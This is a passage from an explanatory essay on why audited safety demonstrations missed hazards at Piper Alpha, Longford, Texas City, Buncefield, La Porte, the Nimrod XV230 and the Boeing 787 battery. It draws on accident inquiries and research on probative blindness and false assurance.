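# Why audited safety demonstrations can fail to reveal hazards in high-risk industries

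## What is a safety demonstration, and what does an audit of it check?

A safety demonstration is the collection of documents, tests and arguments an organisation uses to show others that an activity is acceptably safe. Aircraft makers, refineries, offshore oil operators and dam owners produce them because the people who live with the risk, and the officials who license the activity, can seldom examine the machinery themselves. A safety audit is a systematic check of an organisation, site or product against stated criteria, by either insiders or outsiders.

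A site can pass such a check and still have a disaster. On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. *Buncefield*, the account of the causes by the British regulators (the Competent Authority), concluded that the site's systems for filling tanks were deficient and that staff did not follow them properly, although independent auditors had examined those systems. How surprising this is depends on what the auditors examined, and an invented example can illustrate the possibilities.

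Suppose gas flows into one end of a steel vessel in a chemical plant and out of the other. If the outlet blocks while gas keeps flowing in, the pressure rises until the steel tears. A spring holds a relief valve on top of the vessel shut until the pressure reaches a set level, when the valve opens and lets gas escape to a safe place. The pressurised gas is the hazard, which means it can do harm. The valve is a barrier, which is a device, procedure or action that should stop the hazard from doing harm. Plants usually rely on several barriers in a row. The Buncefield tank had a gauge with alarms and, above it, an independent switch that should have shut off the flow, but the gauge stuck and the switch did not work.

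Auditors spend most of their time on barriers because those are what a plant can show them. A site may have every listed barrier in good order and still have none against a hazard that nobody wrote down.

### Four forms of demonstration

Product certification comes first. The manufacturer tests the valve's design, writes up the results and pays for both. An authorised body checks the results against a standard and issues a formal statement that the valve meets it. The manufacturer may then sell the valve.

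The chain is much longer for an aircraft. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, trace it for the lithium-ion batteries of the Boeing 787. GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, tested the cells. Thales, which designed the subsystem around them, used GS Yuasa's figures in a quantitative risk assessment. Boeing reviewed that work and used it in its own assessment of the aircraft's electrical power system, which the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, then reviewed. The officials who decide whether an aircraft may carry passengers were therefore reading an analysis that rested on two other companies' analyses.

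A certificate covers a design, but not whether a fitter at a particular plant bolts the valve on the right way round. The second form of demonstration, the safety case, comes closer to covering that. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the vessel, it would set out how the pressure could rise, why the relief valve is enough to deal with it, and the supporting calculation. The operator pays for the case and either writes it or hires consultants to do so, and the regulator assesses it. In British waters, an operator may not run an offshore installation without a safety case that the regulator has accepted. The 1992 regulations also require the operator to have an adequate management system and to arrange its own audits (Blackmore and Shannon, *Risk-Based Safety Management Auditing*, 1995). On land, the equivalent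 document is a safety report. Under the Irish Health & Safety Authority's *Guidance to Inspectors on the Assessment of Safety Reports* (2017), an inspector can accept the report, ask for more information, or reject it as seriously deficient and require a new one.

A management-system audit focuses on the safety management system more than on the valve itself. This system consists of the policies, procedures, responsibilities and records through which the company manages risk. *Learning from major incidents related to process safety audits* (Gyenes, 2021) defines such an audit as a systematic examination of how far a site conforms with defined standards and recognised good practice. Site staff supply the records. The auditors may come from head office, a sister plant or an outside firm, and the company normally pays them in each case. A pass may earn a certificate, or good standing in a trade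 scheme such as Responsible Care, which the American Chemistry Council runs for its members. Often a pass gives no legal permission, and directors or customers simply take it as a sign that they can carry on as before.

The fourth form is the regulator's inspection. Government inspectors visit, choose what to look at, and collect some of the evidence themselves, though they too depend on the company's records. Taxpayers usually fund them, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, charges operators of major-hazard sites for its time. The HSE's *Understanding COMAH*, a guide to the British major-accident regulations, describes the regulator's approach as sampling the critical control measures relevant to the hazards present. An inspector may therefore check the file on one relief valve but not the files on forty others. The plant keeps running if the inspector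 finds nothing wrong, but an inspector who finds a serious problem can order repairs or stop the work.

These forms overlap in practice. Staff in the HSE's offshore division, where Blackmore and Shannon worked, carried out some 20 corporate-level management audits in three years and used them partly to judge compliance with the safety case regulations.

### One valve, four questions

An auditor can check in a few minutes, from the plant's files, whether a maintenance procedure exists for the vessel's relief valve. An outside auditor made roughly this kind of check in 2007 at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, where a release of highly toxic methyl mercaptan killed four workers in 2014. Gyenes reports that the auditor passed the plant's gas detection system because it existed, without evaluating whether it could warn anybody in time.

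A more persistent auditor asks whether the records show that technicians followed the procedure. Le Coze and Dupré (2012), in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits*, describe this as routine in management-system audits, where the auditor asks for evidence such as vessel inspection results or a signature proving that someone consulted an expert. But even complete records can be false. Blackmore and Shannon report that, during audits of two North Sea construction projects, inspectors found full quality-assurance papers for equipment that was missing or wrongly installed. One project had no fire detection system. On the other, builders had wrongly installed the relief-line isolation valves, which can cut a relief valve off from the vessel it protects. Those valves also sent signals to an emergency shutdown system that could not function, even though it had a full set of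 test documents. In another audit, the records listed a shift team as fully trained to run a gas turbine, but the team had attended the course on the morning after a night shift and was too tired to take it in.

An auditor may ask to see a valve open. A technician puts it on a test bench, raises the pressure and watches it lift at the right point. This is far better evidence than a signature, but it shows only that the valve worked on the bench that day. The independent switch at Buncefield was tested periodically, and it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position afterwards. According to the Competent Authority, the contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was an anti-tampering device and did not fit it, so each test could leave the switch unable to work.

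Even if the valve opens and the technician has put it back properly, with a clear path from the vessel, it may be too small for today's flow. Suppose the designers sized it to release 10 tonnes of gas an hour, the most the feed line could then deliver, and the plant has since raised production so that the line delivers 14. If the outlet blocks, the valve opens when it should, but at the pressure the designers allowed for, 4 tonnes an hour more gas enters the vessel than leaves it. The flow through a fully open valve is roughly proportional to the absolute pressure behind it. If the feed continues, the outflow therefore matches the inflow only at about 1.4 times the pressure the designers allowed for, provided the vessel lasts that long. The answer to every earlier question can still truthfully be yes. To check the valve's size, the auditor has to find out what has changed in the plant since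 the sizing calculation and be able to redo that calculation.

Blackmore and Shannon's list of ways to overpressure a vessel includes misidentified relief systems, blocked vents, inadequate testing of shutdowns, and surges that exceed the relief capacity.

A fifth question, whether the design criterion covers every hazard, may be missing from the list. The ventilation system in the La Porte building was designed to supply enough fresh air to keep flammable gas below 25 per cent of the concentration at which it could explode. The building also held two highly toxic materials, chlorine and methyl mercaptan, but the design took no account of people breathing them, as US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigators explain in *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019). An auditor who confirmed that the fans met their design basis would have checked the protection against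 explosion but not against poisoning.

### Finding out and showing

An auditor learns more from some of the four questions than from others, but a pass on any of them can make the same impression on a reader. Rae and Alexander's terms for three kinds of safety work help describe this difference. "Ensurance" makes a system safer directly, as when an operator fits a larger valve. Assessment finds out how safe the system is, as when an engineer recalculates the flow. Assurance gives others confidence that it is safe, as when the operator shows the calculation to a regulator. One activity may do several of these jobs. In Rae and Alexander's example, engineers try to prove formally that a design meets its safety requirements. They aim to demonstrate safety, but the attempt may also expose a fault in the design or an ambiguity in the requirements.

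Regulators typically assume that an activity that can demonstrate safety would also have revealed any danger. This is reasonable for the flow calculation but hardly true for the existence of a procedure, since the same procedure would be on file whether or not the valve was big enough. False assurance is confidence that the evidence does not justify, and Rae and Alexander call an activity that produces it "probatively blind".

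Audits can give false assurance even in companies that care about safety. Blackmore and Shannon describe a multinational offshore company with an open, enthusiastic culture and a commitment to high standards. Its internal auditors worked mechanically through a proprietary system and reported high compliance. The HSE's auditors found unreliable plant, an under-resourced maintenance department, offshore managers who did not recognise bad practice, and senior managers with little effective control over any of it. The company doubted these findings at first, but after its own review it changed its whole approach to auditing. The account warrants some caution because it comes from the regulator whose method it recommends, but the company's decision to change its approach is some evidence in its favour.

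### Process safety and everyday injuries

Much false assurance comes from measuring the wrong kind of safety. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases, while occupational safety means preventing everyday injuries such as falls, cuts and crushed fingers. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. On 20 April 2010, a ceremony aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, marked seven years without a lost-time incident, an injury that keeps someone off work. The well blew out the same day and 11 people died.

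Injury figures can fail to reveal a hazard such as the undersized relief valve. Falls happen often enough for a site to count them each year and see whether they are becoming less common. But the vessel's outlet may not block for twenty years, and until it does, the valve adds nothing to the injury figures.

Auditors can be drawn to the more visible safety measures. Process-safety staff told Le Coze and Dupré that auditors seemed more interested in whether people used pedestrian crossings and whether the paint was visible than in barriers such as a sensor on the process. This evidence comes from interviews, mainly in the chemical industry, with people who had their own reasons to be irritated by auditors, and Le Coze and Dupré do not say how common the habit is. But they also spent several days observing one site, and agreed with its engineers that the audits had left out changes that altered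 how the site worked: a new director, the replacement of an experienced safety manager by a younger one whose expertise was in process engineering, and changes in subcontracting and training.

### Never examined, missed, or found and left

When a vessel bursts after an audit, people tend to say that the audit failed, which can mean at least three different things. The auditors may never have checked relief capacity because their terms of reference covered only maintenance records. They may have checked it but accepted a calculation that used the old flow rate. Or they may have reported that the relief valve was too small, and nobody replaced it. A wider scope would help in the first case and a more capable auditor in the second. Neither would help in the third, because whoever received the report failed to act on it.

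DuPont's La Porte site had more than one such audit. In 2007, an outside auditor reviewed the gas detection system but missed its flaws. The CSB found that DuPont had set the alarms well above safe exposure limits, and that the building had no lights or sirens to tell the people inside to leave. According to Gyenes, one more third-party audit and six self-audits followed before the accident. Between 2012 and 2014, the site also completed compliance audits that lasted five times as long as the Responsible Care audits, but these too failed to identify and resolve the deficiencies that contributed to the release.

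DuPont's auditors had identified the ventilation as a safety concern about five years before the deaths, but the company did not resolve it. On the night of the release, neither of the two rooftop fans was running, despite an "urgent" work order nearly a month old. The CSB adds that working fans would probably not have saved the four workers, because so much gas escaped. Failing to act on an audit finding can therefore be a management failure even if acting on it would not have prevented the accident.

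Gyenes compares La Porte with BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Management there had been told of serious concerns found by auditors and internal studies, and she treats the lack of follow-up as the main lesson.

There is some evidence that such failures recur across industries. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) collected passages from 44 major accident reports where investigators said what an audit could have done but did not. They sorted these into nine kinds of failure, including known problems that people allowed to get worse, a preference for paperwork over operations, and audits that missed a threat while praising the site's performance. The sample contains only accidents, and the investigators wrote with hindsight, so the study cannot show how often auditors find a hazard in time and get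 someone to fix it.

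## What had the audits said before Piper Alpha, Longford and Texas City?

Auditors and internal reviewers had been telling managers at BP's Texas City refinery for years that the site handled process safety badly. Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in each of the two summers before its destruction and overlooked faults that a public inquiry later thought easy to find. At Longford, an Australian gas plant, Esso had never done the hazard study from which an auditor could have learned what to look for. Accidents alone cannot show how often audits succeed, but investigators went through these records closely enough to separate the hazards that nobody examined from those that auditors missed and those that managers knew about and did not fix.

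### Piper Alpha

Occidental Petroleum's Piper Alpha platform, about 110 miles from Aberdeen, had 226 people aboard on the evening of 6 July 1988. One of its two pumps for condensate, a light and very flammable liquid, cut out. The night shift tried to start the other, which was down for maintenance. They did not know that the day shift had also removed a relief valve from that pump's discharge pipe and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight.

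Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, described the rest in a speech thirty years later. Condensate escaped and exploded, the blast brought down a wall next to the oil-extraction area, and a large oil fire followed. Within an hour and a half, several high-pressure gas pipelines on the platform had ruptured. The disaster killed 167 people, two of them rescuers. Most of the equipment stayed on the seabed and key witnesses had died, so Cullen's account of the first leak is his best inference.

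The night shift did not know about the valve because the permit-to-work system had broken down. A permit to work is a form that authorises a specific job on a specific piece of equipment. Staff issue all of a platform's permits from one central point so that nobody starts a machine that somebody else has taken apart. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which condenses Cullen's report, the spare pump had two permits, one for repairing it and one for testing the relief valve. The valve job was unfinished when the day shift ended, so the supervisor suspended its permit and returned it to the control room, but did not tell the operators where the job stood. At the handover, the outgoing staff mentioned the pump but not the valve. Neither permit referred to the other, and staff had probably filed them in different rooms. When the working pump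 failed, the control room staff knew only about the repair and put the spare pump back into service.

Staff routinely took such shortcuts. They often left out signatures and gas-test results, supervisors left permits on a desk instead of handing them over in person, and operators signed off jobs without inspecting them. The lead safety operator monitored the permit system and reported no problems. Managers did not check for themselves and assumed from the lack of reported problems that the system was working, although a senior maintenance technician had complained about the permits at a headquarters meeting earlier that year.

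Occidental could also have learned from an accident in September 1987, when a rigger died after the night shift improvised part of a lifting job without the extra permit it needed and with too little information from the day shift. The company's board of inquiry did not examine how well the maintenance supervisors handed over to each other, and Cullen found that its corrective actions had no lasting effect. The Department of Energy, which then regulated offshore safety, also investigated, and a court fined Occidental.

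The department inspected the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, nine months after the rigger's death and weeks before the disaster. Its inspectors looked at a sample of the installation and judged the whole from that. Vielvoye (1990), a trade journalist, quotes Cullen's verdict that the inspections were "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". The inspectors missed several deficiencies that Cullen called clear-cut and readily ascertainable.

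The faults in Piper Alpha's permit system were very probably within the scope of the inspection, which missed them. An inspector who read through a stack of permit forms would have seen the missing signatures. Other faults were no harder to find. The rules required an evacuation drill every week, but the records for one six-month period showed 13, about half the required number. In May 1988, tests showed that about half the sprinkler heads were blocked in the module where the fires would later be worst, so Occidental already had that result when the inspectors came in June. These hazards were also within the scope of the inspection, but the inspectors missed them.

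How far the inspectors were to blame is less clear. In the Commons debate (Hansard, 1990), the opposition's Frank Dobson claimed that the department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, did not confirm the figure but admitted difficulties in recruiting. Some matters were also outside the inspectors' remit. A week after the disaster, a minister told Parliament that a separate body, the certifying authority, was responsible for inspecting the modules for structural fire safety (Hansard, 1988). Cullen accepted that the department was short of staff but doubted whether this type of inspection could ever show how well an operator managed safety.

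The inspectors did find some things wrong. Wakeham, defending the inspections in part, told the Commons that they had shown up a number of deficiencies, including some for which Occidental had been successfully prosecuted. But he had his department to protect, and the prosecution he described followed the investigation of the rigger's death, so it is poor evidence that routine inspection worked.

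An earlier fire-protection audit had found a more important problem. When divers were in the water, the crew switched the platform's diesel fire pumps to manual control, so somebody had to go to the pumps to start them. The auditors recommended in 1983 that Occidental stop doing this, but the crew were still doing it five years later, and after the explosion nobody could reach the pumps. The water might not have achieved much anyway, because so many sprinkler heads were blocked.

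Managers had also received warnings about the gas pipelines, from engineers rather than auditors. Consultants told them in 1986 that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight and that the pipelines would take hours to depressurise. In 1987, a member of the loss-prevention department warned of the danger to people on the platform. Early in 1988, the facilities engineering manager advised that a fire fed by a large store of oil or gas could destroy the structure's strength in 10 to 15 minutes.

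Managers did not accept that this would happen. They rejected fireproofing the steel and installing isolation valves on the seabed as impractical, and relied instead on emergency shutdown valves and a limited water-deluge system. The first explosion made both useless. Cullen did not recommend making seabed valves compulsory straight away, but he criticised how the managers had made their decision. He found that Occidental had relied on opinion and had never systematically identified and assessed its major hazards.

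In a remark that Blackmore and Shannon quote, he said that its leaders believed the right things about safety but did not get involved in the precise actions required or see them through. His remedy included more auditing, but of a different kind. Operators would audit their own safety management systems, and the regulator would review a selection of those audits and add its own where necessary.

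### Longford

On 25 September 1998, condensate got into a stream of oil that Esso's Longford plant used in processing gas for the state of Victoria. Kenney, Boult and Pitblado explain in *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia* that more of the stream than usual boiled off as vapour, which made it colder. A pump that circulated warm oil then shut down. Without the warm oil, a reboiler, a vessel for heating liquid, became so cold that its steel turned brittle, and it fractured when the warm oil returned. The escaping vapour caught fire, killing two employees and injuring eight. The loss of gas affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses and cost about 1.3 billion Australian dollars, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*.

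The Royal Commission into the Longford disaster concluded that Esso had not trained its employees properly, and that supervisors and senior managers did not know enough to deal with the dangers of a pump shutdown. Oil & Gas Journal's *Commission blames Esso for Longford disaster* (1999) reports that the commissioners also criticised a lack of firm operating and safety procedures.

A process hazard analysis, in which a team works through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or a temperature fell, could have supplied some of that knowledge. A team that asked what would happen to the reboiler without warm oil would have had to consider the metal getting cold. The Lloyd's Market Association (2025), which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, lists the lack of this analysis among Longford's failings, along with poor alarm management, incomplete investigation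 of incidents, and poor plant performance that nobody challenged after Esso centralised its engineering support.

Longford is the clearest case of a hazard that nobody examined. If no study has identified cold as a danger to the reboiler, operators have no procedure or training for it, and an auditor may still find that they followed every procedure and attended every course. An auditor could have found out that the study was missing by asking for it, but would have had to know that the plant needed one and to treat its absence as more serious than missing paperwork.

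The training failure was harder to see from the files. The Lloyd's Market Association warns of a stark difference between how much a company values its training and how well an operator can actually handle a plant in trouble. To find out what the operators could do, someone would have had to ask them an awkward question, such as what they would do if the warm oil stopped flowing.

### Texas City

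On 23 March 2005, operators at Texas City were restarting a unit that included a distillation tower. They pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out, contrary to the written procedure. The alarms and instruments meant to show a high level gave false readings. The tower overfilled, and liquid flowed out through the pipe at its top into a blowdown drum, a vessel that collects such discharges and vents them through an open stack. The drum filled as well, liquid shot out of the stack, and the vapour ignited. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured.

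Gyenes lists what auditors and other reviewers had reported in the years before. The last column below applies the three outcomes to each.

| Who looked | What they reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internal studies | Serious concern about a major incident, after more than 80 hydrocarbon releases in 2000–2001 | Found and left |
| Audits and studies, 2002–2004 | Inadequate awareness of hazards and understanding of process safety, and no early-warning system | Found and left |
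| External audits, 2003 and 2004 | An inadequate system for investigating incidents | Found and left |
| Review of the unit's hazard study, 2003 | Nothing on earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic | Missed |
| External audit against ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management | Managers were not dealing robustly with problems that inspections and audits had already identified | Found and left |
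| Internal report, a few months before the explosion | Safety was not a priority, and casualties could follow within 12 to 18 months | Found and left |

Poor incident reporting contributed to the review's one clear miss. Eight serious incidents involved the blowdown drum between 1994 and 2004, and the refinery did not effectively report or investigate them. People reviewing a hazard study depend on incident records. External auditors identified the poor reporting in 2003 and 2004. If managers had acted on the 2003 audit, they might have re-examined the drum's history before the explosion.

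Gyenes reports that BP's management took no follow-up action on the audit findings. Managers could say in their defence that the findings were general, but that would excuse only a slow or clumsy response. None of the findings that Gyenes lists concerned a tower that operators could overfill, or the occupied temporary trailers that stood close to the processing units and made the explosion's effects worse. According to Cullen, the siting of the trailers had developed through custom and practice, and BP's own investigation found that people on the site accepted much higher levels of risk than at comparable installations. An auditor who reports poor hazard awareness describes the condition that led to the trailers being there, but does not identify the trailers themselves. Such a finding is harder to act on than a report of a faulty valve, because managers can start a training programme, record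 the finding as closed, and leave the trailers where they are.

BP also used its audits for a narrow purpose. After the explosion, the independent Baker Panel reviewed safety at the company's American refineries. Allford's *The process safety audit* quotes the panel's finding that the audits concentrated on compliance and on verifying that the management systems required by law were in place. The panel saw no sign that BP used them to learn whether those systems delivered the safety it wanted, or how its sites compared with the best in the industry. In this respect, the hazards at Texas City were among those that nobody examined, so a single refinery had all three kinds of failure.

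### Why a low injury rate misled

IOGP, the international association of oil and gas producers, reports that Cullen named five accidents in which human factors played a part, including Texas City, Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon. One factor he identified was that people took a low rate of personal injuries as a sign of good process safety.

A gas release that disperses without hurting anybody does not raise an injury rate based on lost working days, and neither does an undersized relief valve. More than 80 releases in two years are a serious warning, but someone who tracks only that rate may not notice them.

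A refinery's injury rate can fall while its risk of a major explosion rises. Suppose a refinery has ten lost-time injuries a year, and a campaign about handrails, gloves and driving cuts them to five. Over the same period, worn instruments and postponed repairs raise the yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20. The expected number of deaths from explosions rises from 0.15 a year to 0.75, but the refinery still has a 77 per cent chance of getting through the next five years without an explosion (0.95⁵). During those years, its managers would probably take the good injury record as a sign that their approach to safety worked.

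The campaign would have been worth running for the five fewer people hurt each year, but it did not improve the instruments or the repairs. Esso made a related mistake at Longford by excluding process-safety indicators, an omission that Lloyd's Market Association criticises.

The way companies organise audits can encourage the confusion. In a European Process Safety Centre survey of its members, two-thirds of the respondents, all large multinationals, covered process safety within general audits of safety, health and the environment. Allford sees advantages in this, mainly that a site has fewer audits to deal with. But it is difficult to find auditors who know several subjects well enough to examine them all at once. A team that understands everyday hazards such as ladders better than process equipment such as distillation towers can still produce a full report that is called a safety audit.

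### Buncefield

The gauge that stuck at the Buncefield depot nine months after Texas City had stuck before. Cullen, drawing on the official investigation, said there were clear signs that the equipment was not fit for its purpose, and that staff made repeated temporary fixes without asking why it kept failing. Various pressures had made keeping the process running their main concern.

The HSE found that auditing and monitoring at Buncefield concentrated on whether a system was in place. Auditors did not test how good the systems were or, most importantly in the HSE's view, check whether anybody used them or whether they worked. The auditors had examined the system that was supposed to control the hazard, but nobody had examined the hazard itself.

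This is nearly the same complaint as the Baker Panel's, made by different investigators in a different country. Allford summarises the two as saying that companies tend to check whether they do what they say they do, and pay less attention to whether it is what they should be doing. Cullen had wanted operators to audit their safety management to find out whether it worked, but the companies at Texas City and Buncefield had management-system audits and still did not know.

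Checking that a system exists would have exposed the missing hazard analysis at Longford, but it was no use at Buncefield, where the systems existed. The HSE also warned against expecting too much from better audits alone. It gave higher priority to making sure that people throughout an organisation understand the major risks and the equipment that controls them, and to having systems and a culture that detect the signs of failure.

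### Findings without an owner

Where auditors did find the problem, as at Texas City or with the fire pumps on Piper Alpha, a more thorough audit would only have added another finding. Cullen's speech covered two transport disasters that help explain how a finding can have no effect.

London Underground had investigated fires before the one that destroyed part of King's Cross station in 1987. The investigators had proposed cleaning the escalators' running tracks better and replacing wooden parts with metal. Nobody was responsible for getting these recommendations considered at the right level, and they got lost. The investigators had no incentive to pursue them, and other staff had no incentive to carry them out. The directors regarded fires as an occupational hazard of running an underground railway.

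In the other case, captains did pursue the problem. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank off Zeebrugge in 1987 because it had sailed with its bow doors open. Other ships in the fleet had done the same, and their captains had asked for indicator lights to show whether the doors were shut. Managers at head office ignored and mocked the requests. After the sinking, the company fitted the lights to its remaining ships in a few days.

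## How can a hazard survive a safety case or an aircraft certificate?

Managers at Texas City did not act on the written warnings they had. The Royal Air Force (RAF) and Boeing instead had documents in which engineers went through an aircraft's hazards and argued that each was under control. Some of those arguments were wrong, and several reviewers accepted them before a fire or a crash exposed the mistakes.

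A safety case argues for a main claim, for example that an aircraft is acceptably safe. The writer divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. One of these claims is usually that engineers have dealt with every hazard they identified. The evidence for it is the hazard log, a register of the hazards, their causes and the measures against them. Many engineers draw the argument as a tree of boxes, in a style called goal-structured notation. The drawing shows whether each claim has evidence under it, but readers have to read the log to find out whether its evidence is any good.

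Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, listed common traps in writing safety cases. In one, the writer claims in the diagram that engineers have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, but refers the reader to a hazard log that does not fully support this claim. Haddon-Cave (2017) recommended Kelly's list to an audience of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He had seen an extreme example of this trap as the lawyer who led the review of a military aircraft accident.

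### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and collected in a compartment low in the fuselage. A duct carrying very hot air ran through the same compartment and ignited the fuel. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no automatic fire suppression.

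BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is reasonable for the source of the fuel, since most of the wreckage disappeared and Haddon-Cave kept a leaking coupling as his second possibility. But he had no doubt about the duct, and a competent safety case would have had to address fuel reaching it from any source.

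The danger had built up in stages. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, and its successor extended the hot-air system in about 1979 and made in-flight refuelling a permanent feature in about 1989. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft, which gave the Ministry of Defence a reason to examine the combined result.

Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems did the first two phases, which included identifying and assessing the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Many had only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the duct, logged as Hazard H73, was both open and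 unclassified.

An open entry can be an honest record of unfinished analysis, and a customer who reads it knows what remains to be done. But BAE Systems gave the impression at the handover meetings that the task was complete, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much it had left open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without reading any of them. In his later speech, Haddon-Cave recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

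The project team then had to rate the hazards that were still outstanding. It rated H73 "Tolerable", on grounds that the review called manifestly inadequate. On the Nimrod, the danger was listed in a register but the people responsible for it rated it wrongly, whereas at Longford nobody had done the study that would have identified the danger of cold metal.

A widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" helps explain how a hazard could survive its safety case. The aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, so people treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. Anyone who already believes an aircraft is safe will probably see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork and be inclined to close it by rating it "Tolerable".

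The Nimrod's thirty years of flying were evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than they seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment had existed for only about half that time, and the RAF flew the Nimrods much harder from the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The aircraft were also ageing, and the ministry kept postponing their retirement. The record therefore came largely from younger aircraft doing less demanding work, some of them without the equipment that probably spilled the fuel. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which the review said should have been a wake-up call.

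Rae and Alexander call an activity probatively blind only if people intend or expect it to provide new information about safety, but it leaves the organisation's beliefs unchanged. The Nimrod safety case certainly left beliefs unchanged. It is less clear that people intended or expected it to provide new information, because many of those working on it seem not to have expected to learn anything.

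The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, might have challenged the assumption, but they took no part in writing the safety case and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote them from decades-old design documents. They described the aircraft as designed and ignored wear and deterioration. He thought some safety cases were long partly to justify the consultants' fees.

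### The Boeing 787's battery

The engineers who assessed the Boeing 787's batteries did far more technical work than this and still reached a badly wrong answer. If the thin layers inside a lithium-ion cell touch, the cell short-circuits and heats up. The heat can speed up chemical reactions that release more heat, until temperature and pressure rise out of control, which engineers call thermal runaway. The cell then vents gas and flammable liquid. If it overheats its neighbours, the runaway can spread through the whole battery.

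On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire aboard a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston, after the passengers and crew had left. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), one of the battery's eight cells short-circuited and the other seven then failed. Nine days later, a battery of the same model vented on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight, and the pilots made an emergency landing.

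Boeing had predicted that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but the whole fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed. At the predicted rate, the expected number of ventings in that time was about 0.005, and the chance of two or more, if they were independent, was about 1 in 74,000. Even if the prediction is read as a rate for each of the two such batteries on an aircraft, the chance was only about 1 in 18,000. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate well, but they are enough to show that something was wrong with the prediction.

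Boeing's analysts classified a battery venting with fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous, one step less severe. Overcharging was the only cause of fire they knew of, so Boeing required the design to make overcharging extremely improbable, at one occurrence in a billion flight hours. They listed internal short circuits among several causes of venting without fire. The analysis did not consider that a short circuit in one cell could spread to the rest.

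Engineers can imitate an internal short circuit by driving a nail into a cell so that its layers touch. GS Yuasa, which made the batteries, tested them this way during development, and the results gave Boeing no reason to expect thermal runaway to spread. But the NTSB found that GS Yuasa had not tested the battery under the most severe conditions possible in service, and that the battery it tested differed from the final design.

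GS Yuasa and Thales then passed that evidence to Boeing, which passed it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the FAA accepted Boeing's safety assessment. Someone at Boeing or the FAA could have checked the calculations and found them correct. To discover that the runaway could spread, they would have had to question whether the test represented the battery on the aircraft, or ask for another test.

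Two accidents during development might have prompted that question. In November 2006, a development battery went into thermal runaway and caused a fire at Securaplane, which was working on the charging system. The investigators never established the cause, but suspected an internal short circuit followed by overcharging of at least one other cell. In July 2009, another battery vented during a test of the electrical system. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa attributed this to an internal short circuit after repeated deep discharging and fast recharging, and GS Yuasa redesigned the battery. Both explanations involved charging, so they fitted the existing view that charging was the main danger. Boeing completed its safety assessment two months after the second accident.

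FAA staff decided that the existing rules did not adequately cover lithium-ion batteries, and noted in 2006 that these were much more susceptible to thermal runaway than older types. The agency then issued nine special requirements for the 787, which Boeing had to show it met. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators' finding on the probable cause included Boeing's failure to require that the design limit the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and the FAA's failure to notice the omission.

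Thales audited GS Yuasa's factory in June 2011 and September 2012 and found 11 discrepancies, none of which directly concerned the manufacture of batteries or cells. GS Yuasa corrected all 11. Boeing relied on Thales to audit GS Yuasa and did not do so itself. It relied partly on an outside certification company to check Thales. Boeing had an inspector at the factory, but the contract limited the inspector to specified checklist items. The FAA used an automated process to choose which suppliers to evaluate, and it passed over GS Yuasa because the agency regarded the battery as a redundant system and therefore not critical.

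When the NTSB visited the factory after the fire, it saw that welding produced loose debris and that flattening the cells could wrinkle the layers inside. Either defect could lead to an internal short circuit. The factory scanned every finished cell, but the scan could not reliably detect these defects. Boeing's own auditors, also visiting after the fire, recorded 17 failures to comply with its requirements across the suppliers they visited. An earlier visit would have given Boeing its first direct look, though it might not have found as much, because people look harder after an accident.

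Boeing modified the battery and enclosed it in a steel case, with a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The steel case protects the people on board even if a cell fails for a reason nobody has thought of, a possibility the original argument could not cover.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

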